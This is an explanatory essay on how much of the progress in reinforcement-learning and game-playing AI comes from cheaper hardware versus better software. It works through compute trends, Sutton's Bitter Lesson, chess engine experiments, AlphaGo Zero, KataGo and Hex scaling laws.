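# Hardware progress, reinforcement-learning agents, and whether compute alone predicts AI capability

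## Reinforcement learning, computing power and the three claims to be tested

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains software by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. Researchers have used it to build programs that play board games and video games, control robots and carry out tasks with language. All of this takes a great deal of arithmetic, which has been getting cheaper for decades. That raises the question of how much of the progress comes from better computers and how much from better ideas. Discussions of that question often conflate three claims, even though one can be true while another is false. The claims are that cheaper hardware makes competent agents affordable, that growth in computing power accounts for most AI progress, and that computing power alone can forecast what AI systems will be able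 to do.

### The learning loop

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is whatever it interacts with, such as a game, a simulator or a set of tasks. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe the loop between them in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. Training changes the agent's rule for picking actions (its policy) to increase its total reward over the long run. Nobody tells the agent which action was correct, so it has to find out by trying.

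The book's opening chapter, *Introduction*, works through tic-tac-toe. The player keeps a table with one number for every board position, its current estimate of the chance of winning from there. Positions with three Xs in a row start at 1, lost and drawn positions at 0, and everything else at 0.5. On most turns the player moves to the reachable position with the highest number. Now and then it moves at random instead, since otherwise it would never discover that a neglected move was better. After each non-random move it shifts the value V of the earlier position, S, toward the value of the later one, S′:

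V(S) ← V(S) + α [V(S′) − V(S)]

Here α is a small step size. If α is 0.1 and the player makes a winning move from a position still valued at 0.5, that position's value rises to 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.55. When a later game passes through the position one move earlier, its value rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, credit for the win spreads back to the opening moves, and if α shrinks properly, the values converge on the true chances of winning against that opponent.

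A table is enough for tic-tac-toe because nine squares allow fewer than 20,000 arrangements of X, O and blank. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. In the 1990s Gerry Tesauro combined the same update rule with a neural network, which estimates the value of a new position from similar ones it was trained on. His program eventually played better than the best humans. Running and adjusting a network takes far more arithmetic than looking up a table, and the networks have grown a lot since.

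### What a training run costs

Compute means the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and a chip's speed is its FLOP per second (FLOP/s). An RL agent consumes compute twice: once to run the environment that produces its experience, and again to run the network and update it from that experience. So, roughly:

training FLOP = (FLOP per frame × frames) + cost of simulation

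A frame is one step of experience. FLOP per frame covers both choosing an action and updating the network afterwards, and it rises with the size of the network. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) treats total compute as proportional to (N + Nₑ) × E, where N is the number of parameters in the network, E is the number of interactions with the environment, and Nₑ is the size of a network that would take as much compute to run as simulating one interaction. The paper uses this formula to derive a rule of thumb that practitioners already had, that using a network that takes much less compute to run than its simulator is usually wasteful, at least when training starts from scratch.

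Suppose a network needs 10¹⁰ FLOP per frame and trains on a billion frames. Training then takes 10¹⁹ FLOP, not counting simulation. A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s would finish in 25,000 seconds, or about 7 hours. Sustained speeds on real workloads are lower than the peak speeds on specification sheets. The largest known training run in the records of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware and training runs, was for the language model Grok 4. It used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take the same chip about 40,000 years.

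The 7-hour figure assumes that the simulator can produce a billion frames in 25,000 seconds, or 40,000 frames a second. If one copy of the simulator produces 1,000 a second, the run needs 40 copies in parallel. With a single copy, the run would take eleven and a half days, the chip would be idle for most of that time, and a faster chip would not shorten it. The relative amounts of computing needed for simulation and for learning vary a lot between cases. Epoch AI attributes most of the training compute for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two of DeepMind's Go programs, to simulated games that generated data, and it leaves both out of its general trend for that reason.

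Both parts of the computation grow in proportion to the number of frames, so an algorithm that needs half as many frames halves the total on any hardware. This is why researchers care so much about sample efficiency, meaning how little experience an agent needs to reach a given skill. Current methods do badly on this measure. In StarPilot, a side-scrolling shooter, Hilton and colleagues found that a person reaches a score of around 20 after a few episodes, while their network, extrapolated to unlimited size, needs 18 million interactions, about 10,000 times as many as the person. They concede that the comparison is unfair, since the person can already see.

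### Why compute has grown faster than chips have improved

Hardware progress, in the narrow sense, is growth in price-performance, the computing speed that a dollar buys. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown much faster, because developers have also spent more money and trained for longer.

In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about 5× a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) gives the same figure for frontier language models since 2020. Price-performance has grown more slowly, with the average dollar spent on AI chips buying about 49% more performance each year since 2023, by Epoch AI's estimate. That is a doubling every 1.7 years, which is still faster than the historical rates Epoch AI lists of 2 years for Moore's law and 2.3 years for an older series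 on the price-performance of ordinary processors.

Growth factors multiply, so the way to divide credit among them is to compare their logarithms. Cheaper hardware supplies

ln 1.49 / ln 5 = 0.40 / 1.61 ≈ 25%

of the growth in frontier training compute. The remaining factor, 5 / 1.49, is about 3.4× a year, and it should correspond to rising budgets. It does: Epoch AI estimates separately that training costs climb by 3.5× annually.

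The quarter is a rough estimate because the two trends cover different periods, and the 90% interval on price-performance growth (36% to 66% a year) puts the share anywhere from 19% to 31%. Using the older Epoch figure reported in Rahman (2024), *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*, would lower the share to 16%. Price-performance also improves unevenly. Epoch AI found that it grew only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Cheaper hardware accounts for less than half of the total in all of these cases.

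Another breakdown leaves out prices. Epoch AI estimates that since 2018 the speed of each chip has grown 1.41× a year, the number of chips in a run 1.69× and the length of a run 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, these account for roughly a quarter, two fifths and a third of the growth. Speed per chip differs from speed per dollar, since a new chip can be both faster and more expensive, so it is partly luck that both breakdowns give "a quarter". Longer runs will probably be the first of the three to stop contributing. Epoch AI sees economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and expects frontier runs to reach that length around 2027. Developers would then have to buy chips even faster or accept slower growth.

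So the growth in a chart of training compute mostly reflects increased spending. At 5× a year, a thousandfold increase takes a little over four years. If budgets and run lengths stopped growing and only price-performance kept improving, it would take about seventeen years.

### Measuring what the compute buys

To say that more compute gives a better agent, one needs a scale for "better". For games the usual one is Elo, a rating system that chess players adopted in the 1960s. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a win, is

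expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Players with equal Elo ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 100-point lead raises the higher-rated player's expected score to 0.64, a 200-point lead to 0.76 and a 400-point lead to 0.91. Every 400 points of lead multiply the odds by ten, whatever the players' ratings. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players that produced them, so a program's Elo against other programs is not directly comparable to a grandmaster's Elo against people.

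A scaling law is a fitted formula that gives performance as a function of compute, model size or amount of data. The simplest is a power law, error = a × C^(−b), where C is compute and the constants a and b are estimated from experiments. Each tenfold increase in compute then cuts the error by the same proportion, which is about 21% if b is 0.1. Developers can fit the curve to small, cheap training runs and use it to predict the performance of an expensive one. Bengio and colleagues report that the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size. They also warn that it is empirical and may break down outside the tested range, and that it covers technical metrics, which can improve as predicted without the product becoming more useful.

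In RL, a further problem is that reward may not rise smoothly with skill. Hilton and colleagues again use StarPilot as the example: an agent needs some ability at aiming and dodging to average 5 or 10 points, but hardly any more to average 15 or 20. A curve fitted to the score would therefore reflect the game's design as well as the agent's learning. Elo-type ratings help with this. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) adapts them to single-player games and finds them much more predictable than average reward, with laws that hold for runs up to a hundred times larger than those used to fit them. That range is useful for planning the next experiment but short for forecasting, since frontier training compute grows a hundredfold in under three years.

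Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from software progress. Software progress here means that better algorithms or data reduce the compute needed for a fixed capability. If this year's methods need a third of the compute that last year's did, 10²⁶ FLOP today are equivalent to 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP last year. Bengio and colleagues cite a threefold yearly gain as the central estimate for language models, though the underlying studies are consistent with anything from 2× to 6×.

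Software progress of about 3× a year, combined with 5× growth in training compute, makes effective compute grow about 15× a year. On a logarithmic scale, training compute accounts for 59% of that growth, or between 47% and 70% depending on the software estimate used. Cheaper hardware alone accounts for about 15%. The calculation assumes that a software improvement multiplies effective compute by the same factor at every scale. That assumption is doubtful, and the calculation can't properly account for an improvement that helps only in large runs.

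### Sutton's essay

The best-known argument for putting compute first is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), by one of the two textbook authors. It reviews 70 years of AI research and concludes that general methods that make use of computation are ultimately the most effective, by a large margin. Sutton attributes this to the falling cost of computation. Researchers tend to work as though their computing power were fixed, in which case they can improve performance only by building in human knowledge of the problem. But over slightly more time than a typical research project takes, vastly more computation becomes available. The built-in knowledge helps at first, then progress levels off, and an approach based on large-scale search or learning eventually overtakes it.

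He supports this with four examples. In chess, a program using deep search on special hardware beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Go programs had similar success twenty years later, using search and position values they learned by playing against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by the US defence research agency DARPA, statistical models defeated systems built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks displaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. He advises building in only methods that keep improving as computation grows, and names search and learning as the two that seem to do so without limit.

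The essay is fairly weak evidence. It is short and contains no measurements, its author chose the cases, and he never separates what faster machines contributed from what better programs did. He also gives ideas a larger role than some of his readers do. In his account, abundant computation helped once researchers had found a way to use it, and the modern vision networks he praises still have convolution built in, which is a human idea about how images work. The essay supports a view about which kind of method to pursue, but it offers no formula for forecasting a capability.

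### The three claims

The claim that hardware progress lowers the cost of competent agents in many domains is the most modest of the three. Part of it is arithmetic. If computing power per dollar grows 1.49× a year, a fixed training run costs about a fifth as much after four years. Whether the claim holds in many domains is an open question. Supporting evidence would be an old algorithm reaching the same skill for less money on newer machines, or becoming practical for the first time because of them, in settings as different as board games and robotics. Evidence against it would be domains where the main expense is something cheaper chips do not reduce, such as a slow simulator, hours on a physical robot or human labour, or where the breakthrough came from a new algorithm on existing hardware.

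Testing the claim that compute growth accounts for most AI progress requires experiments that change one factor at a time, such as running old software on new machines and new software on old machines, then comparing how much of the gain each recovers. Epoch AI describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", although scale there includes data and electrical power as well as compute. The 47% to 70% range above also leans toward compute but doesn't settle the question. Some algorithms are only worth using at large scale, so their gains depend on both software and compute. Finding better algorithms also takes compute, and Bengio and colleagues note that research and development makes up the bulk of AI companies' compute spending. If experiments are the bottleneck, part of what looks like software progress is indirectly due to compute. However, an argument made in 2018 gives research effort more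 weight than compute.

The claim that compute alone can forecast capability is the strongest of the three, and it does not follow from the other two. Compute could cause most progress and still forecast it badly if other factors have large, irregular effects. It could also forecast well without being the cause, because compute, budgets and research staff have all grown together over time. The right test is to predict systems' capabilities from compute before they are built, with a stated margin of error, and check whether the predictions hold across developers and methods. Finding systems with similar compute and very different abilities would be evidence against the claim, as would a forecast that improves markedly once it includes the developer, release date or training data.

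Some evidence already counts against the claim that compute alone predicts capability. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it outperforms GPT-4.5 on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. At the frontier, it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (which work through intermediate steps before answering) came out, compared with 6 points a year for models without that training. Yet Epoch fits one steady 5× trend to training compute for the whole period since 2020. Reasoning models also use more compute when they answer, and perhaps that should count too. But a forecaster would then need to know in advance how much compute goes into training, how much goes into answering, and what each is worth, none of which can be read from a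 total in FLOP.

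## Chess and Go programs: separating the hardware's share from the software's

Old chess programs still run and can play new ones on any machine. That makes chess the easiest place to test whether better computers or better programs account for progress, and the ratings go back to 1957. Most of the programs in that record search through possible moves and evaluate positions with rules that programmers wrote and adjusted over many years, so they are not RL agents. But no RL system has a record nearly as long, and separating the contributions of hardware and software poses the same difficulty for both.

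### How a chess program picks a move

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and estimates how good the resulting positions are. A ply is one move by one player. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gives the example of a simplified game in which each player always has 10 moves to choose from. Looking four plies ahead means evaluating 10⁴ = 10,000 positions, and looking six plies ahead means evaluating a million. Each extra ply takes ten times the computing power, however far ahead the program already looks. So one would expect strength to rise by roughly the same amount each time computing power is multiplied by the same factor.

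Better software can improve either the evaluation or the search. A more accurate evaluation makes a shallow search more reliable, but it usually takes longer to compute. A program can also discard bad moves without examining what follows them. If it could safely ignore 5 of the 10 moves in each position, a six-ply search would examine 5⁶ ≈ 15,600 positions instead of a million, which is 64 times fewer. In a three-ply search, ignoring the same share of moves would reduce the number of positions only by a factor of 8. The amount of computing power a software improvement replaces can therefore depend on how fast the machine is.

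### Elo against computing power

Thompson and his co-authors collected ratings and computing power for chess and Go programs and fitted a straight line to Elo against the logarithm of computing power. They had 31 data points for chess, from matches against people up to 2006 and from the computer championship after that, and 104 for Go, all since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power went with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go, or about 73 points per doubling. R², the fraction of the variation in Elo that the line accounts for, was 0.88 in chess and 0.49 in Go. Thompson and his co-authors take the chess figure to mean that computing power explains 88% of the variation in performance and that everything else, including better algorithms, explains 12%.

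That reading fails if computing power and algorithms both improve steadily over time. Suppose that

Elo = a × log₁₀C + s × t

where C is computing power, t is the year, a is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power and s is the yearly gain from better software. If log₁₀C also grows by a steady amount g each year, then t is just log₁₀C divided by g (leaving out constants), and the equation becomes

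Elo = (a + s/g) × log₁₀C

If computing power and software both improve at constant rates, a regression of Elo on the logarithm of computing power alone has a slope of a + s/g and an R² of 1, whatever the true split between hardware and software. Here a is the Elo gained per tenfold increase in computing power, s is the Elo gained per year from better software, and g is the annual growth in computing power in powers of ten. In the chess data g is 0.14, or growth of 38% a year. If faster machines contributed nothing and better software ideas added 34 Elo a year, the fitted slope would be 34 / 0.14 ≈ 243 points per tenfold increase, almost exactly what the paper found.

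The lower R² in Go does not mean that computing power mattered less there. Go programs' computing power grew about 390-million-fold over the period, or 95% a year, which is 0.29 on the log scale. Multiplying that by the slope of 246 gives about 71 Elo a year, roughly 85% of the average gain of 84 Elo a year since the 1970s. As with the chess figure, the slope may include software gains. But the same regression has an R² of 49%, so R² can't be computing power's share of the improvement. Noisy data also lower R², and the Go ratings are estimates from opponents' ranks and handicap stones.

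A better test, in the paper's appendix, compares changes in Elo with changes in computing power from one data point to the next, which removes the shared trend. The estimate for Go remains fairly strong, at 209 points per tenfold increase in computing power, with an R² of 0.24. The estimate for chess drops to 93 points, with a standard error of 55 and an R² of 0.03. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is strict, because it requires new hardware to improve play immediately, and programmers need time to learn to use it.

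Their main reply is that there is evidence for causation that doesn't depend on the regressions. Engineers in these fields have given a fixed program more computing power and watched it improve. US government weather forecasters, for instance, let a model run for two hours instead of one to find out whether a machine twice as fast would be worth buying. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, expected to gain about 200 Elo points from each tenfold increase in speed. Owners have also paid heavily for bigger machines, which they probably wouldn't have done if the machines made no difference.

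This is a good argument that a is well above zero, but it provides no evidence about s, and the dispute is over their relative size. The paper's conclusion is also more careful than its headline figures, since it attributes the gains to computing power together with the algorithm changes needed to use it. Go provides a clear example of the two arriving together. In 2006 a new search method, Monte Carlo tree search, greatly improved Go programs, and in 2008 the developers of one of them, MoGo, decided that it was worth running on supercomputers. On a chart of strength against computing power, all of the improvement would appear to come from the supercomputers.

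A 2013 survey by Katja Grace, quoted in AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress*, put hardware's share lower, at about half of the progress in both chess and Go, and called the chess estimates very noisy.

### New programs on old machines, and old programs on new ones

A more direct approach is to hold one factor fixed. A contributor to the web forum LessWrong who writes as hippke did this with Stockfish, a leading open-source chess program. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021), hippke took Stockfish 8, released in 2016, and slowed it down to the speeds of 1990s computers. The program played a match against a copy of itself with half the computation per move. The slower copy then became the reference for the next halving, and so on twelve times over. These are some of the results:

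| Positions examined per move | Elo | Elo lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | (starting point) |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The individual losses vary irregularly. One halving lowered the rating by 108 points, and the next two lowered it by 67 and 53. A 14-point gap means an expected score of 52 out of 100, and it came from a match of only 100 games, so it could easily be chance. But the overall pattern is far too large to be noise. The first four halvings together lowered the rating by 97 points, and the last four lowered it by 899.

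The Elo gained from doubling computing power therefore shrinks as machines get faster, from a large gain on a slow machine to a very small one on a fast machine. Yet the historical data follow a straight line, with the best programs of each period gaining about 73 points per doubling. If every program levels off on faster machines, this suggests that new software makes up the difference. The argument isn't conclusive, partly because programs level off at different points. Stockfish 8 was gaining less than 70 points per doubling by about 1 million positions per move, while Houdini 3 still gained 70 at up to 4 million.

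hippke's original purpose was to measure what *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) defines as a hardware overhang: a situation in which there is already enough computing power but the algorithms are not yet good enough to use it. The first estimate was that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. The 2021 experiment replaced general ratings of processor speed with measured Stockfish speeds, and moved the date to 1997, the year of Kasparov's defeat. Programs written at the time reached that level on an ordinary PC only in about 2006. The hardware was therefore ready nearly ten years before the software.

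The table shows roughly how much the software had improved. Stockfish 8 reaches Kasparov's rating at between 70,000 and 140,000 positions per move, whereas Deep Blue, with 480 special-purpose chess chips, examined 200 million positions per second. The dates are approximate because they depend on treating ratings from computer tournaments as equivalent to human ones, and because the slowed-down program kept more memory than a 1990s PC would have had. hippke also describes the overhang as two to three orders of magnitude in compute, which looks high for ten years, since the processor speeds listed in the 2021 post rise by an average factor of a little over 30 per decade.

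*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) reports the reverse experiment, running an old program on a new machine. hippke first tried Rebel 6.0, a strong program from the 1990s, but it lost all 1,000 games against a modern Stockfish, which made the gap impossible to measure. hippke then compared Stockfish 3 (2013) with Stockfish 13 (2021). On equal hardware, Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13 (the stated range is 30 to 35). Over the same eight years, the speed of a good processor costing under $1,000 rose about 8 times, from 10 million to 78 million positions a second.

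Both numbers are close to powers of two, so the decomposition is simple:

- hardware: 8 = 2³, or three doublings
- software: 32 = 2⁵, or five doublings
- together: 8 × 32 = 256 = 2⁸, or eight doublings

The hardware's share of the gain in effective compute is 3/8, or about 38%, and the software's is 62%.

hippke also gives a split in Elo. Eight times the computation raised Stockfish 3 by 189 points. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, where versions play each other and the differences come out larger. Dividing 189 by each of these, hippke concludes that compute explains 30% to 50% of progress. But both gaps come from matches on equal hardware, so they measure the software's contribution alone. The total improvement should include the hardware's contribution too, which makes the hardware's share 189 / (189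 + 379) = 33% or 189 / (189 + 631) = 23%.

These percentages are uncertain. If returns diminish, three of the five doublings should close more than three fifths of the gap, but in these games they closed half of it or less, so at least one of the measurements is inaccurate. All the games were also very fast, at 30 seconds or less. The software's share also includes some compute. Since version 12, Stockfish has evaluated positions with a small neural network, which had to be trained before the match. An experiment that counts only the computation used during play attributes the resulting improvement entirely to software.

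Stockfish provides a much better basis than a regression for separating hardware's contribution from software's, and on this evidence hardware contributed the smaller part of recent progress in chess. Hardware progress was still enough to make strong play cheap. According to Thompson and colleagues, the cost of the machines running top chess programs peaked with Deep Blue in 1996 and 1997 and has fallen since, while the programs kept getting stronger.

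### Why the direction of the swap matters

hippke's 2021 experiments were a response to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who had offered prizes of up to $10,000 for them in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). Christiano wanted to know how quickly research effort improves software. He noticed that the answer depends on the machine used for the comparison, because programmers write for the computers they have. Progress in chess then has three sources: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers.

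To separate them, he proposed two matches. In the first, the old program runs on the hardware of its day, and the experimenter finds the least computation the new program needs to beat it. This measures improvement at the task the old program was written for. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much computation the old program needs to keep up. This measures adaptation as well as improvement, because the old program wasn't designed to use so much computing power.

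Christiano suggests that the new program might need only 1% of the old hardware to match the old program, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new hardware to match the new one. The software would then be 100 times better by the first measure (6.6 doublings) and 10,000 times better by the second (13.3 doublings). If hardware had improved 1,000-fold in the meantime, or about 10 doublings, its share of the same progress would be 60% when measured on the old hardware and 43% when measured on the new.

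The simplified game with 10 moves per turn shows how this can happen. Discarding half the moves shrank the search by a factor of 8 at three plies and 64 at six, so the same idea would seem much less valuable when measured on a slow machine than on a fast one. Researchers have since looked for this effect, called scale-dependent improvement, in the training of language models. In practice, adapting software to hardware also involves memory and processor cores. One commenter on Christiano's post noted that modern engines use much larger tables of stored positions than old ones, and another that Stockfish is unusually good at using many cores at once. Stockfish's developers test each change in thousands of very fast games, so it is most thoroughly tuned for searches of a few million positions.

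The match between Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 13 measures how much computation the old program needs to equal the new one, so its five doublings include some adaptation. Over eight years, adaptation is probably a small part of the total. It would be much larger between programs 25 years apart, but hippke didn't run both matches on one pair of programs in either post, so the adaptation effect in chess remains unmeasured. Part of the gain requires both the new program and the new machine, so any division that adds up to 100% has to assign that part by convention.

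Some readers objected that chess was a poor guide to AI in general. One argued that people have studied it for so long only because progress was slow, and that its programs improved by accumulating chess-specific tricks, with no fundamental insight. Christiano answered that machine learning also advances by slowly accumulating small tricks, and that chess has the advantage of a single measure of performance over many decades. The objection still has some force, because a field chosen for its smooth record will not show what happens when a new method replaces the old ones, as happened in Go.

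### Go: from search to self-play

After each player has made one move, a chess board can be in 400 positions and a Go board in about 130,000, so looking ahead takes much more computation in Go. AlphaGo, which DeepMind built in 2015, reduced the amount of search needed by using neural networks to suggest moves and judge positions. DeepMind trained the networks partly on the games of human experts and partly by reinforcement learning. AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016.

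AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. It started from random play and learned through self-play, meaning that its opponents were copies of itself. Its network takes in a board position and produces two outputs: a probability for each possible move, and an estimate of who will win. Before each move the program runs a Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. At each step down the tree it follows the move c with the highest value of

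V(c) + k × P(c) × √N / (1 + n(c))

V(c) is the average result found so far after that move, P(c) is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has continued from the current position, n(c) is the number of times it chose this move, and k is a constant. A move that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried gets a large bonus. The bonus shrinks as n(c) grows, so the choice depends more on V(c).

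After each practice game, training shifts the network's move probabilities toward the moves that the search explored most, and its win estimate toward the actual result. The next search then starts from better guesses and produces better training examples. This cycle requires an enormous number of network evaluations, since each move of each game takes hundreds.

DeepMind achieved this with a very large training run. OpenAI's 2018 chart *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* puts AlphaGo Zero's training compute at 300,000 times that of AlexNet, the network that started the deep learning boom in 2012. Multiplying OpenAI's figure for AlexNet by 300,000 gives about 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, while Epoch AI's database lists about 3 × 10²³. A twofold difference is normal for such estimates, and OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* identifies AlphaGo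 Zero and an intermediate version, AlphaGo Master, as the first two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any model before them.

The extra training let the program play well on much less hardware. The version that beat Lee Sedol played on 48 of Google's TPU chips. AlphaGo Zero played on four, and after three days of training it beat that version 100 games to 0. DeepMind had moved computation from playing to training, a trade-off that later work on scaling laws for AlphaZero agents measured in small games. Thompson and colleagues' regression measures computing power as the machine's speed in FLOP/s, so a program that plays better on fewer chips looks like progress without more compute.

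AlphaGo Zero also shows that total training compute, measured in FLOP, is a poor guide to what a system can do. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) cites an analysis by Alex Lyzhov which found that GPT-3, the largest language model of 2020, took only 1.5 times as much compute to train as AlphaGo Zero, which plays Go. GPT-3 writes text on almost any subject. A forecaster in 2017 who knew only how much compute the next record-breaking model would use could not have predicted whether it would play Go or write text.

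### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

Other developers soon copied the method. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on RL and games, lists reimplementations of AlphaGo Zero by Facebook (ELF OpenGo) and Tencent (PhoenixGo), as well as Leela, which used computing contributed by volunteers. Facebook trained its version for about two weeks on 2,000 Nvidia V100 chips, a total of 74 GPU-years. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years. KataGo therefore needed roughly a fiftieth of the computing time on the same kind of chip. At the recent rate of improvement in hardware price-performance, 49% a year, better hardware alone would take nearly ten years to cut the cost of training as much.

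The following figures compare the Go programs on a common scale. The two for ELF OpenGo and KataGo are calculated from GPU time, assuming that a V100 sustains a third of its peak low-precision speed of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so they are accurate to within an order of magnitude at best.

| Program | Rough training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 4 × 10²¹ | Where the range for large-scale models starts in Sevilla and colleagues |
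| AlphaGo Zero | 1.5 to 3 × 10²³ | OpenAI; Epoch AI's database |
| ELF OpenGo | 10²³ | 74 GPU-years |
| KataGo, 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | 1.4 GPU-years |

One of several changes that contributed to the saving addresses a conflict within self-play. Each game yields only one result for training the win estimate, so that part of the network benefits from many quick games. But the move probabilities need long searches, because the result of a short search rarely differs from the network's initial output. AlphaZero, DeepMind's version for several board games, used 800 playouts on every move. KataGo does a long search on a random quarter of its moves and a short one on the rest, and trains only on the moves with a long search. With searches of 600 and 100 positions, the average is 0.25 × 600 + 0.75 × 100 = 225 positions per move, so the same computation yields about 2.7 times as many games as using long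 searches on every move.

Another change lets KataGo's network learn more from each game by training it to predict the final score and which player will own each point on the board, as well as the winner. If KataGo loses because it misjudged one corner, the error shows up in that corner, which gives the network more specific feedback than the result alone.

Wu tested these ideas by removing one at a time and measuring how much longer training took to reach the same Elo:

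| Component removed | Increase in training time |
|---|---|
| Mixed long and short searches | 1.37× |
| Forced exploration, with wasted visits removed from the training data | 1.25× |
| Network layers that summarise the whole board | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30× |
| Predicting ownership and score | 1.65× |
| Hand-written Go features and small optimisations | 1.55× |

The product of the techniques' separate gains is about 9.1, which leaves a factor of more than five in the claimed fifty-fold saving unexplained. Wu suspects that 9.1 is too low, since the test runs lasted only two days and several of the techniques were still becoming more effective when they ended. He attributes some of the rest to differences in engineering. KataGo also started with small networks and enlarged them as it learned, which none of these tests examined. The fifty-fold claim also rests on an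 estimate of the total number of network evaluations, a measure Wu himself calls crude. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) credits KataGo's changes with improving efficiency by several orders of magnitude over earlier work such as ELF OpenGo, which is more than Wu's comparison supports.

The last two rows of the table are specific to Go, and together they give a factor of 2.6. According to Sutton, built-in knowledge of this kind should help for a while and then stop helping. In KataGo it was worth about as much as two and a half years of cheaper chips, and it was still speeding up learning at a strength that Wu compares to that of human professionals. The techniques in the other four rows give a factor of 3.6 and might work in other games, though this remains to be shown for each game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) took several ideas from KataGo and warns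 that their usefulness depends on the game, because finishing more long Go games may require using the same compute differently from producing more searched chess positions.

KataGo is good evidence that strong agents have become affordable, but most of its reduction in cost came from software. Wu notes that people have used his code to reach strong amateur level within days on a single GPU. Cheap hardware was still necessary. A commenter on Christiano's post reported that KataGo, running on one processor core with no search beyond a single evaluation, plays at a high amateur level, a level that older programs could not match on large clusters. The commenter credited hardware that had made neural networks practical, since the search methods were old. An older computer might have been able to run the finished network, but it could not feasibly have trained it.

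KataGo's developers later used more compute despite the saving. According to *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's latest networks had trained for over 15,000 GPU-days by 2022, about 29 times as many as the run that beat ELF OpenGo, and were stronger than the networks from that run.

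## Small games and test environments: scaling laws for agents trained from scratch

The historical ratings for chess and Go mix the effects of better machines and better software, because both improved over the same years. Training many agents with one algorithm and varying only the compute avoids that problem. Doing this for Go on a full-sized board would take too much compute, so researchers have turned to smaller games, where a few graphics cards can handle a whole series of training runs. They can also fit a formula to low-compute runs and check it against high-compute ones, which is close to the test needed for the claim about forecasting.

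### Hex on boards of seven sizes

Hex is a two-player game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a diamond-shaped board with an unbroken chain of pieces. The rules work on a board of any size, so an experimenter can make the game harder just by enlarging the board. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, used AlphaZero's self-play method to train about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Their networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved 2,800 copies of the agents at different stages of training and rated them by playing them against each other, with 1,024 games per pair. A program called MoHex plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9, so Jones used it to set perfect play at 0 Elo, a level the best agents reached.

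Jones then took the highest Elo that any agent reached at each amount of training compute. The curve has the same shape on every board. With very little compute, agents play no better than at random. Elo then climbs in a straight line against the logarithm of compute until it levels off at perfect play. The fitted formula for the climb is

Elo = 510 × log₁₀C − 430 × b − 4400

where C is training compute in FLOP and b is the width of the board. A tenfold increase in compute therefore adds about 500 Elo. Setting Elo to 0 gives the compute needed for perfect play:

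log₁₀C = (430 × b + 4400) / 510

This comes to about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP on a 3×3 board and 1.6 × 10¹⁶ on a 9×9 board. Each step up in board size multiplies the requirement by 10^(430/510), or about 7. Even so, the fastest agent to master the 9×9 board trained in a little under three hours on one consumer graphics card, and all the training took about 500 GPU-hours.

More unusually, when Jones fitted the formula only to smaller boards, it gave good predictions for larger ones, and the error shrank quickly as more boards were included in the fit. AI forecasters would also like to predict performance on tasks harder than any in their data, but the harder task here was only the same game on a larger board. There is also no evidence that the formula holds beyond 9×9. According to the formula, perfect play on a 19×19 board would require about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than ten times the training compute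 of AlphaGo Zero, and there would be no perfect player to check the result against.

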